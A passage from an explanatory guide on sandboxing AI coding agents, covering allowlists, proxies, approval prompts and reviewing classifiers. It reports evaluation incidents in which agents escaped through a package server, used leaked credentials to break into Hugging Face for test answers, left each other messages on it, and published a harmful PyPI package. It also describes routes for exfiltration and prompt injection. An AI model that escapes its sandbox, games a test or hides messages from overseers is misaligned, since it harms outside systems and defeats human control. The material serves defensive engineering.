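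- language servers, which analyse code for the agent, and small helpers such as the command that draws the status line
- shell commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox
- commands that failed in the sandbox and that someone, or a rule, has allowed to run again outside it

An allowlist rule can unexpectedly let a command run outside the sandbox. Suppose Ana has allowed `make *` to avoid repeated prompts. If the sandbox blocks something in `make test`, the model may request a retry outside the sandbox, and her rule allows it without a prompt. The strict sandbox mode setting turns these retries off.

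Excluded commands can run outside the sandbox using files the agent edited inside it. For example, Docker Compose starts containers as described in a project file. If Ana excludes `docker compose` from the sandbox, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run Docker Compose with it outside.

Codex has similar gaps. Its permission profiles cover local commands, while MCP servers, app connections and browser tools have separate controls.

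Some programs can also run before any boundary exists. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported that Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Any start-up hook in those settings ran immediately, so opening a stranger's project could execute the stranger's code. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything the project configures.

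The general remedy is to put the whole runtime inside the boundary, using the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic says sandboxing shell commands isn't sufficient by itself for fully unattended runs. But the larger boundary also has to permit what the runtime itself needs to do. For Claude Code, the programmer has to allow writing to its settings folder and contacting its model, and then protect the sensitive files in that folder.

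Running the whole agent inside the sandbox can also cause practical trouble. Anthropic first ran its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a virtual machine. When the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine but kept code execution inside it. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with databases and other programs on the host.

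### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's guidance comes from its AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems. It treats three controls as mandatory and six as recommended:

| Control | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Mandatory | Stop data from leaving and outsiders from taking control |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Protect start-up files and installed programs |
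| Block writes to agent configuration everywhere | Mandatory | Protect hooks, skills and MCP settings |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hide secrets and details of the computer |
| Sandbox the whole development environment | Recommended | Include hooks, skills and start-up scripts |
| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Contain attacks on the kernel |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Keep one approval from covering later actions |
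| Supply secrets only where needed | Recommended | Keep them out of the agent's environment |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Prevent old code and secrets from piling up |

A user may approve an ordinary write outside the workspace, but nobody should be able to approve a change to an agent configuration file through the agent. The user has to edit those files by hand. An organisation's list of forbidden paths should also override any approval.

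I would move the limit on reads into the mandatory group, because the model's provider receives whatever the agent reads, and secrets could also leak through any other permitted destination. NVIDIA's order makes sense if the network control works perfectly, since a secret that can't leave the sandbox does little harm.

NVIDIA's guidance mainly concerns prompt injection and explicitly leaves out harm from a model's mistakes. It recommends letting an agent read and write freely inside the workspace, apart from configuration files, so an agent doing the clean-up could follow all nine controls and still delete the release in `build`.

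### Is a partial sandbox worse than none?

Pi's developers decided not to build in a sandbox. They argue in its security documentation, quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". People who think they are protected may give the agent more freedom or watch it less closely. If the sandbox covers only some tools, they could be worse off than if they had known they had no protection. Pi runs its tools with the user's full rights and leaves isolation to extensions, one of which uses a small virtual machine.

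The list of what Claude Code leaves outside its sandbox supports Pi's point. So does the first Windows version of Codex. Its network limits stopped ordinary tools but not a program that ignored the settings, which is partly why OpenAI replaced it.

But Pi's argument is about a sandbox *inside the program*, and an operating system can enforce a partial boundary from outside. Where that boundary applies, a test or an installation script can't simply ignore it, and permission rules are weakest against such code. The built-in file tools are less of a concern, because each performs a known operation whose path the runtime can check.

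Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This measures convenience, not safety, but people are more likely to keep a protection that doesn't constantly interrupt them.

On balance, a partial sandbox is worth having if its documentation lists what it doesn't cover and the user doesn't relax the controls on those parts. Pi's developers are right to worry about a partial sandbox that lacks such a list.

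### Scoring the strength of a boundary

The word "sandboxed" can describe anything from an ignored setting to a separate machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, first published in March 2026, tries to make it more precise. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records of what happened. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4. For the release folder, the scale could work like this:

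| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | The agent can delete the folder |
| 1 | A process can ignore the limit | A setting asks scripts to skip the folder |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit | The runtime refuses a deletion call |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and the process can't undo it | The folder is read-only for every process in the sandbox |
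| 4 | The thing to protect isn't there | The virtual machine has no copy of the folder |

A second number, from 0 to 3, describes how finely someone can adjust the control. E2B, a service that runs agents in microVMs, scores 4.1 for separation from the host, which means the separation has a strength of 4 and users can only turn the control on or off. It scores 1.1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets in its environment.

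The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the highest score in each layer. This works if both products control the same processes. If they don't, the result is too generous. Claude Code scores 3 for files, which fits its shell sandbox, but its editing tool relies on permission rules, and its hooks run with the user's full access. A more cautious calculation would score each route to the same effect and take the weakest:

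strength = min over routes (max over the controls on that route)

For deleting the release, the shell route would score 3 if the sandbox made the folder read-only. The editing tool would score 2 and an unrestricted hook would score 0, so the result is 0. Ana may have no hook that deletes anything. If so, the low score only identifies which part to check.

The taxonomy's first version covers 26 products and was still open for community review when it came out. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the head of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all the taxonomy's scores were inferred from documentation. The scale is therefore more useful for asking precise questions than for ranking products.

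### Deleting and testing in the clean-up

For the clean-up, making the whole project writable is more than the agent needs. It doesn't have to edit source code, and each of its three jobs changes different files. If the runtime starts a new sandbox for every command, it could use these limits:

| Job | Folders it may change | Access to the rest of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Remove old build files | `build/cache` | Read-only |
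| Run the tests | `build/cache`, a temporary folder and a test database | Read-only |
| Install packages | `.venv` and a temporary folder | Read-only |

In all three cases, the sandbox would hide `.env` and everything in Ana's home folder except the project and the programs the job needs. Separate limits for each job would be less practical on Windows, because Codex has to change permissions on the actual files, which can be slow.

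Suppose a damaged tool call turns `rm -r build/cache/2024` into `rm -r build`. The command would delete files in `build/cache`, but the kernel would block it from deleting anything in `build/release`. The kernel would also block a faulty test that tried to erase the release. Claude Cowork offers folders that allow writing but not deletion, but that wouldn't be enough here, because a program could still overwrite a release.

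The sandbox can't separate cache files older than 30 days from newer ones, or detect a release that someone saved in `build/cache`. The clean-up policy still has to require both checks before the command runs.

Under the policy, an agent should also move files to the trash rather than delete them permanently, but a simple sandbox can lead it to delete them. The trash folder is usually in the user's home folder, outside the workspace, so a shell command that moves files there fails, while `rm`, which erases them, succeeds. An agent that looks for a workaround after the error may use `rm`. The runtime could offer a typed `move_to_trash` tool that runs outside the sandbox, but that tool would have to resolve and check every path itself. A trash folder inside the project is simpler, as long as the sandbox allows the clean-up to write to it.

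`make test` resets the test database. If the database server runs outside the sandbox, it performs the reset with its own permissions, and the sandbox's file limits don't apply. Starting a disposable database inside the sandbox keeps the reset away from real data.

Installing a package runs code that its author wrote. In the sandbox, an installation script can't read Ana's keys or change the release folder. But the package stays in `.venv`, and when Ana runs the tests in her own terminal, the package's code runs with all her permissions. She can avoid this by running the tests in a sandbox too. Anthropic's sandbox runtime also works with programs other than Claude Code, so with suitable settings she could type `srt make test`.

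## How much does access to one network address grant?

To install a missing package, the clean-up agent must download a file from a server outside its sandbox. An egress control limits which outside addresses a sandboxed program can contact, usually with a list of allowed host names such as `github.com`. Listing one host name can give the agent far more access than the intended download needs.

### How a request leaves the sandbox

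The sandbox starts with no direct route to the network. In the container set-up that Anthropic describes, both name lookups and direct connections to other hosts fail. The only way out is a channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the programs inside. Suppose Ana's company runs its package server at `packages.acme.example`. An installation then goes like this:

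1. The package manager asks the proxy to connect it to `packages.acme.example`.
2. The proxy compares that name with its list.
3. If the list permits the name, the proxy looks up the server's numeric address, connects to it and passes data in both directions.
4. If not, the proxy refuses and the package manager reports an error.

In the agent firewall that GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes, the proxy checks its blocklist first, then its allowlist, and refuses by default.

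Some programs ignore proxy settings, as they could in Codex's first Windows sandbox. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores them by default in one of its standard ways of fetching a page. If the proxy is the sandbox's only route to the network, the program's connection fails.

Codex has separate switches for network access and the proxy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on the proxy doesn't give commands network access. If a user turns on network access and leaves the proxy off, commands can contact any address.

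### What can the proxy see?

Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts data so that only the program and the server can read it. The proxy can either forward this traffic still encrypted, or decrypt it, check it and encrypt it again.

| Part of the request | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | Visible, as the program gives it | Visible, and the proxy can check it against the request inside |
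| Method, such as GET (read) or POST (send) | Hidden | Visible |
| Path, the part of the address after the host name | Hidden | Visible |
| Credential | Hidden | Visible |
| Content | Hidden, except for its size and timing | Visible |

To decrypt traffic, the proxy has to present its own certificate in place of the server's, and programs in the sandbox have to trust that certificate. GitHub's firewall creates a certificate authority valid for one day and adds it to the sandbox's trusted list. The proxy can then read every password and file that passes through it, so it needs careful protection.

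A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the host name the program gives. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one, and Docker gives a similar warning about its own filter. Decrypting the traffic fixes this because the proxy can then refuse a request whose contents don't match the host name it approved.

### Names, redirects and wildcards

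The owner of a host name decides which numeric address it leads to. If the owner of a listed name points it at an address inside Ana's company network, a proxy that checks only the name would connect the sandbox to an internal system. Codex therefore refuses a listed host if the lookup returns a private address, fails or times out.

A domain's owner can also change its DNS answer between the check and the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. This is similar to replacing a folder with a link after the runtime has checked the path. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A runtime can prevent the attack entirely by connecting to the exact IP address that passed the check.

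A server can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the program to try another address. GitHub, for example, redirects some downloads to `githubusercontent.com`. The program then makes a second request, which the proxy also checks, so the download fails unless both hosts are on the allowlist. If the proxy follows redirects itself, it has to check each new address against the allowlist.

Failures like this tempt people to write broader entries, but the same entry can mean different things in different runtimes. Codex treats a plain domain as one exact host, while GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent also admits every subdomain:

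| Entry | `example.com` | `packages.example.com` |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` in Codex | Allowed | Refused |
| `*.example.com` in Codex | Refused | Allowed |
| `**.example.com` in Codex | Allowed | Allowed |
| `example.com` in GitHub's Copilot firewall | Allowed | Allowed |

A wildcard is especially broad when a site gives each user a subdomain. GitHub's users can publish their own web pages under `github.io`, so `*.github.io` would allow access to all of their pages.

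### From a host name to one account

A more precise rule specifies a host, a method, a path and an account. Coder's *Rules engine documentation* describes a rule format with fields for host, method and path. A rule that omits one of these fields matches every value of it, so `domain=github.com` permits every method and every path on that site.

Git shows how much each part matters. It makes two requests to download changes from a repository (a fetch) and two to send changes to it (a push). Git's description of its protocol gives them as follows:

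| Purpose | Method | End of the address |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare to fetch | GET | `info/refs?service=git-upload-pack` |
| Fetch | POST | `git-upload-pack` |
| Prepare to push | GET | `info/refs?service=git-receive-pack` |
| Push | POST | `git-receive-pack` |

The names describe the server's side, so `upload-pack` is the download. Suppose a code-hosting site holds 1,000 repositories, and a program in the sandbox can make each request with no credential, with Ana's or with a stranger's. An entry for the host alone then permits

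4 × 1,000 × 3 = 12,000

different requests. A stricter rule leaves fewer:

| What the rule permits | Requests left |
|---|---:|
| Anything on the host | 12,000 |
| Only GET on the host | 6,000 |
| GET and POST on the host | 12,000 |
| GET and POST on one repository | 12 |
| Only the two fetch requests on that repository | 6 |
| Those two requests, with Ana's account | 2 |

The GET-only rule blocks fetching as well as pushing, because Git fetches with POST. (An older Git protocol fetches with GET alone, if the server supports it.) Once Ana permits POST so that fetching works, the rule no longer blocks pushing either. Fetch and push requests then differ only at the end of the URL, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to tell them apart.

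GitHub's *Network Permissions* requires decryption for rules about paths, but a path rule can still be too broad. In the Copilot firewall, an entry with a path also covers everything below that path, so an entry for a repository would cover both fetches and pushes.

Real sites offer far more than four requests per repository, including comments, file uploads and account settings, so 12,000 is an underestimate. The count also leaves out what each request contains. A push specifies its branch in the body of the request, so a rule about paths can't limit an agent to one branch. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy that holds the GitHub token for Claude Code's cloud sessions reads the Git request itself and checks, for instance, that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch.

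### Why can a download site carry data out?

People usually add a code-hosting site to an allowlist because an agent needs to download something from it. But the site also accepts uploads, and allowing its host name permits both. A program in the sandbox could put a private file into a repository or a comment, where anyone with access to that page could read it. The program could do this without Ana's account if it had someone else's credential.

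Docker's *Policies* includes `github.com` in its example rule for package managers, then warns that the entry permits access to any content on the site, including what users have posted. Because anyone can post there, an agent could leak data to the site or read a page that contains a prompt injection.

Ready-made lists make broad access easy to grant. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes "Common dependencies", a preset list for Codex's cloud service. Its 71 entries include `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. The clean-up needs none of them, because the company's own server supplies the packages.

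The same service can restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are methods for reading. That allows most package downloads and blocks ordinary uploads. It also reduces how much data can leave in each request, but a read request still sends some out, because the program chooses the URL and the server can record it.

### A permitted service has its own reach

A service on the list usually has network access of its own. A package mirror, for example, keeps copies of public packages and contacts the public collection when it doesn't have one. Let *L* be the services on the sandbox's list, and let R(*s*) be everything that service *s* can contact, directly or through other services. If a program in the sandbox can control those services, it can reach up to

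*L* ∪ ⋃ R(*s*), over all *s* in *L*

A list with one entry can therefore lead to the whole internet. This is the confused deputy problem again.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to its technical report, the agents ran in containers without direct internet access. They got their packages from an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which could reach the internet.

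On 8 July, agents began to exploit a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the public internet through it. The limit on direct connections worked, and blocked one agent that tried to bypass Artifactory. The agents then found credentials online that people had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these to break into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

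Agents had been misusing the same server since May, when they started leaving messages for one another on it. They didn't have to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential with write access, although installing a package only requires read access.

In early July, the agents' activity made the server unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the functions with the known flaw. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The server was still connected to the internet, so the agents were able to gain internet access through a different flaw the next day.

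GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), an analysis from before OpenAI's full report, recommends several remedies:

- Block the functions that a package download never uses, such as those for administrators.
- Let the package proxy contact only the public collections it serves.
- Monitor it for unusual activity, such as long connections, large transfers outward or many requests for packages that don't exist.
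- Protect any service that untrusted programs can reach as if it were directly on the internet.

Restricting the proxy's own connections is probably the most valuable measure, because it helps even when nobody knows about the flaw. An agent that took over the restricted proxy could still reach the public package collections, which accept uploads, but it couldn't reach most of the internet. Blocking unused functions also protects against some undiscovered flaws, but not those in the download function.

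How well monitoring works depends on what people do with the alerts. One of OpenAI's tools reported suspicious activity on 27 June. The staff on duty traced it to the test and to the package server, and decided they didn't need to stop the test.

OpenAI now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another service. It is also adding a second, independent layer of network limits, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still contact. If the second layer also covers those services, a flaw in one of them is no longer enough to let an agent reach the internet.

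### Networks that only seemed closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly believing these were part of the exercise.

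The models got out through a route that was already open, so none had to exploit a flaw. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, Python's public package collection, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Many allowlists include PyPI only so that agents can download packages.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Telling the models they were offline also made them more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones. The AISI incident described earlier also involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but there the internet access was deliberate.

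### Letting the proxy add the credential

If the package server requires a login, it is safer to keep the credential outside the sandbox, as with other secrets. A short-lived credential would limit the damage if a program in the sandbox copied it, but many services don't support one.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that adds credentials to requests from a sandbox. The program sends its request without a credential. The proxy identifies the destination host, adds the credential and forwards the request. It also identifies which sandbox sent the request, so it can use different credentials for different agents.

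For an encrypted service, the proxy has to decrypt the request before it can add a credential. Anthropic describes a way to avoid this, in which the agent calls a typed tool whose code runs outside the sandbox. The tool makes the request with the credential and returns only the result.

Both methods prevent a program from copying the credential out of the sandbox and using it later or from another computer, but the agent can still misuse the credential's permissions through the proxy. If Ana's account can delete a repository and the proxy adds her credential to every request for that site, the agent can delete the repository without ever seeing the credential. Ana can prevent this with a read-only account, a token limited to the permissions the task needs, or rules that restrict request methods and paths.

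Anthropic warns that even when the proxy adds the credential, an agent can still send data to any domain on the proxy's list. A program may also put a stranger's credential in its request, so that an upload goes to the stranger's account. The proxy should therefore remove any credential already in the request before adding its own.

### When should the network be open?

Cloudflare suggests opening the network while a sandbox downloads its packages and closing it afterwards. Codex's cloud service does this by default. Its setup scripts have internet access and can use stored secrets, but the service removes the secrets and disconnects the network before the agent starts work.

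A fixed setup stage doesn't quite suit the clean-up, where missing packages turn up only during the tests. The runtime has to open the network for that one download and close it before the tests run again. It should also close it before the installation, which may run the package's own code. With `pip`, Python's standard package manager, the runtime could use two commands:

```
pip download --only-binary=:all: --require-hashes \
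    -r requirements.lock -d packages

pip install --no-index --find-links=packages \
    --require-hashes -r requirements.lock
```

The first command downloads the files to a folder, so it needs the network. The second installs from that folder offline. The option `--only-binary=:all:` limits `pip` to ready-built packages, because preparing a package from source can require running the package's own code. With `--require-hashes`, `pip` rejects any file that doesn't match the checksum in the lock file.

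### Network rules for the clean-up

Here is a set of rules for Ana's project, assuming that the company's server keeps each package in a folder under `/python`:

```
while deleting files, installing or running tests:
    no network

while downloading packages:
    host      packages.acme.example
    method    GET or HEAD
    path      /python/<name>/*  for each package in the lock file
    account   cleanup-reader, which can only read
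    default   refuse

at the proxy:
    decrypt each request before checking it
    remove any credential, then add cleanup-reader's
    connect only to the address that passed the check
    check every redirect as a new request

at the package server:
    offer cleanup-reader nothing but downloads
    connect only to pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org
    log every request and report unusual ones
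```

In Coder's format, the rule for PyYAML would be:

```
method=GET,HEAD domain=packages.acme.example path=/python/pyyaml/*
```

The rules give these answers while the runtime is downloading packages:

| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Download PyYAML from the company's server | Forward | Every part matches |
| Upload a file to the same server | Refuse | Wrong method |
| Open the server's administration page | Refuse | Wrong path |
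| Download PyYAML directly from `pypi.org` | Refuse | Only the package server may contact it |
| Fetch a repository from `github.com` | Refuse | Wrong host |
| Follow a redirect to an unlisted host | Refuse | The proxy checks the new host |

The package server's own rule lists two hosts because PyPI keeps its index on one and most of its files on the other. Listing the packages by name also leaves a program little room to hide data in the address of a request. If the path rule were `/python/*`, a program could request a package with any name, and the server might pass that name on to PyPI.

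If the company's server has a private address, Codex blocks the connection even if the host name is on its allowlist. A wildcard doesn't override this block. Ana would have to list the exact numeric address or turn on a broader setting that permits local connections. The exact address is better, since the broader setting could also expose databases and other systems on the company's network.

If a test needs a package that isn't in the lock file, no allowed path matches the request, so the proxy blocks the download. The runtime can add a path for that package once Ana approves it under the clean-up policy.

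## When should a person or another model decide?

Under the clean-up policy, Ana decides whether to move old build folders to the trash and whether to install a package that the lock file doesn't list. She couldn't have fully settled either question when she wrote the policy.

### What a policy can't settle in advance

Ana could define "old" in advance, but people often notice the ambiguity only when they see a list of the folders about to be deleted. Nobody knows which package is missing until a test fails.

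Effects that nobody can undo need more care. A rule that is right 99 times out of 100 is good enough if Ana can restore a wrongly deleted folder from the trash, but not if the folder is gone and held the only copy of a release. The threat list in *Agentao* pairs irreversible effects with confirmation and fail-closed execution, which means the runtime refuses the action if a check malfunctions.

For the clean-up, that gives:

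| Step | Answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| List the project's files and their dates | Allow | It changes nothing |
| Run `make test` in the sandbox | Allow | The sandbox protects the releases, and the database is disposable |
| Install a package at its locked version | Allow | The team has already chosen that version |
| Move old cache folders to the trash | Ask | Only Ana knows what she meant by "old" |
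| Install a package that isn't in the lock file | Ask | Nobody could judge it earlier, and its code may later run outside the sandbox |
| Clear a `dist` folder that the policy doesn't mention | Refuse and report | Ana can extend the policy if she wants this |
| Move a release to the trash | Refuse | The request gives no reason to touch a release |
| Erase anything permanently | Refuse | The trash does the same job |

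The agent doesn't have to ask about every cache folder separately. It can show Ana the whole list once, before it moves anything.

### Do people notice a harmful request?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve them without reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that they think more about the overall approach than about a single command.

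To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that the model had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, only slightly more than the model blocked alone.

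This figure comes from Anthropic's own article announcing that the reviewing model would replace prompts by default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong click had no consequences for them. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her own release. Still, it is hard to attribute a catch rate of 5% to these limitations alone.

Independent studies have so far relied mostly on developers' own accounts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. But 76.6% said they look more closely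 at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, so developers who are careful with code don't seem to be much more careful with actions. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest). Heavy users may hear of more problems and see more prompts, which could explain the difference, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys recruited volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

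Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review them, and some wrote rules in advance. The written rules blocked the least overreach. The people who wrote them had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

### When is a prompt worth the interruption?

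Let *p* be the chance that an action is one the user wouldn't want, *H* the harm if it runs, *d* the share of such actions that the reviewer stops, and *c* the cost of interrupting someone. If we ignore wrong refusals, a prompt is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose that one deletion in 100 is wrong, that Ana loses a day's work (480 minutes) to each wrong one, and that answering a prompt takes her half a minute. If she caught every wrong deletion, each prompt would save her 4.8 minutes on average. At the testers' early catch rate of 17%, it would save about 0.8 minutes, which is still more than the prompt takes. At 5%, it would save only 0.24 minutes, less than the time she spends answering it.

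Every unnecessary prompt therefore probably makes the necessary ones less useful. The best way to avoid unnecessary prompts is to set a boundary within which the agent doesn't have to ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Anthropic similarly reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84%. These are again company figures, and the proportions depend on the work and on how restrictive the sandbox is.

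The content of a prompt probably matters too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without checking them. For the clean-up, a prompt that lists each folder, its date and whether Ana can recover it gives her something to check.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. If Ana refuses to let the agent move `build/cache/2024`, she may want to keep that folder, or she may want the agent to stop clearing folders altogether. Salerno and colleagues recommend that runtimes let users say which they mean.

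### What "always allow" leaves behind

Most runtimes let users stop repeated prompts by saving a rule, which can be much broader than the action they approved. When a user of OpenCode chooses "always allow", the runtime looks up how many words identify that type of command. Barbaste and colleagues found that it uses a dictionary of about 130 entries generated by a language model. For `git` the number is two, so approving one commit saves the rule `git commit *`. Similarly, approving an ordinary `git push` would save `git push *`, which also covers a forced push that overwrites other people's work.

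In Copilot CLI, a user can approve a tool once, for the session, or permanently for the current project. But if the user permanently approves a web address, GitHub says the runtime saves its whole domain for all future sessions in any project. A user who permanently approves one documentation page on a code-hosting site therefore approves every page on that site, including pages written by strangers.

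Copilot CLI's `/reset-allowed-tools` command withdraws the current session's approvals and deletes the saved tool approvals for that location. Approved domains are in a different settings file, so the user probably has to remove them by hand.

The longer an approval lasts, the more can change before the runtime uses it again:

| The approval lasts for | What may have changed by the next use |
|---|---|
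| One action | Very little |
| The session | The project's files and the text that the agent has read |
| All sessions | The task, the model and the installed software as well |

NVIDIA says the user has to approve each action that breaks the sandbox's limits, with no saved approvals: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." This is sound, because a user may approve a connection for a download and the agent may use the same permission an hour later to send data out. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a runtime shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

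But if each instance needs a click, many users look for ways to avoid clicking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which is close to allowing everything.

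NVIDIA's rule is therefore realistic only if few actions reach the sandbox's boundary. With 720 prompts in 10,000 actions, people will save broad rules. If Ana widens the sandbox slightly to include the folders and commands she uses every day, she will have few enough prompts left to answer one at a time.

### What does a reviewing model see?

Another way to reduce the number of approval prompts a person sees is to send them to a second model. Codex does this with a feature called Auto-review, and the reviewer is called Guardian. Guardian handles only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox or reaching a blocked website. Turning on Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox.

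According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Guardian receives the exact action and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up with read-only checks, though it rarely does. It then approves or denies the action and gives a reason.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a safer method or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. If Guardian times out or returns an answer the runtime can't read, the action doesn't run. Codex tells the agent that a timeout isn't evidence that the action was dangerous.

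A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. Guardian reviews the retry too and may refuse it again if its policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

Claude Code's classifier receives less than Guardian does. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the runtime removes the agent's other text and all tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and text planted in a file doesn't reach it. However, the classifier also can't check where a value came from. If the agent moves `build/cache/2024` to the trash, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that folder in a listing or made up the name. Guardian might see the listing, though it might also see planted text.

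The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Claude Code also sets aside saved rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as `python *`, so that those commands reach the classifier.

The classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project, because people can review and reverse them with version control. This reason doesn't apply to build output, which Git usually doesn't track. If an agent used the editing tool to overwrite a file in `build/release`, the edit would bypass the classifier, and Git would have no earlier copy.

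In OpenHands, the agent rates the risk of its own action as low, medium, high or unknown, and other checkers can add ratings based on fixed patterns, parsed shell commands or an outside service. The runtime uses the worst rating, and a checker that breaks counts as "high". A separate setting determines whether the runtime requires confirmation for every action, only risky ones or none.

Taking the worst rating catches more, but it also adds up the false alarms. Suppose three independent checkers each miss 20% of harmful actions and each flag 5% of harmless ones. Together they miss

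0.2³ = 0.8%

of the harmful actions and flag

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

of the harmless ones. Real checkers aren't independent, so the true miss rate would be higher.

### How often are the reviewing models wrong?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates, all from their own tests. "Overeager" here means the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions let through | Acceptable actions refused |
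|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls | | 0.4% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |

The figures can't be used to rank the two products, because the tests differ. The 17% is based on only about nine missed actions, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 30%. The 0.7% covers three kinds of attack and rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of those misses weren't serious. Some of the 0.9% may have been correct refusals, given how readily people approve things.

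Because harmful actions are rare, most refusals can be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then at Claude Code's published rates the classifier would block about eight of the ten harmful actions in every 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. That is why the runtime returns a refusal to the agent with a reason instead of ending the session. In OpenAI's snapshot, Guardian denied seven of the 720 requests. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

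Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which planted instructions in material that agents read. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, a setting that also removes the sandbox. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so the test can't show much about what the classifier adds. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

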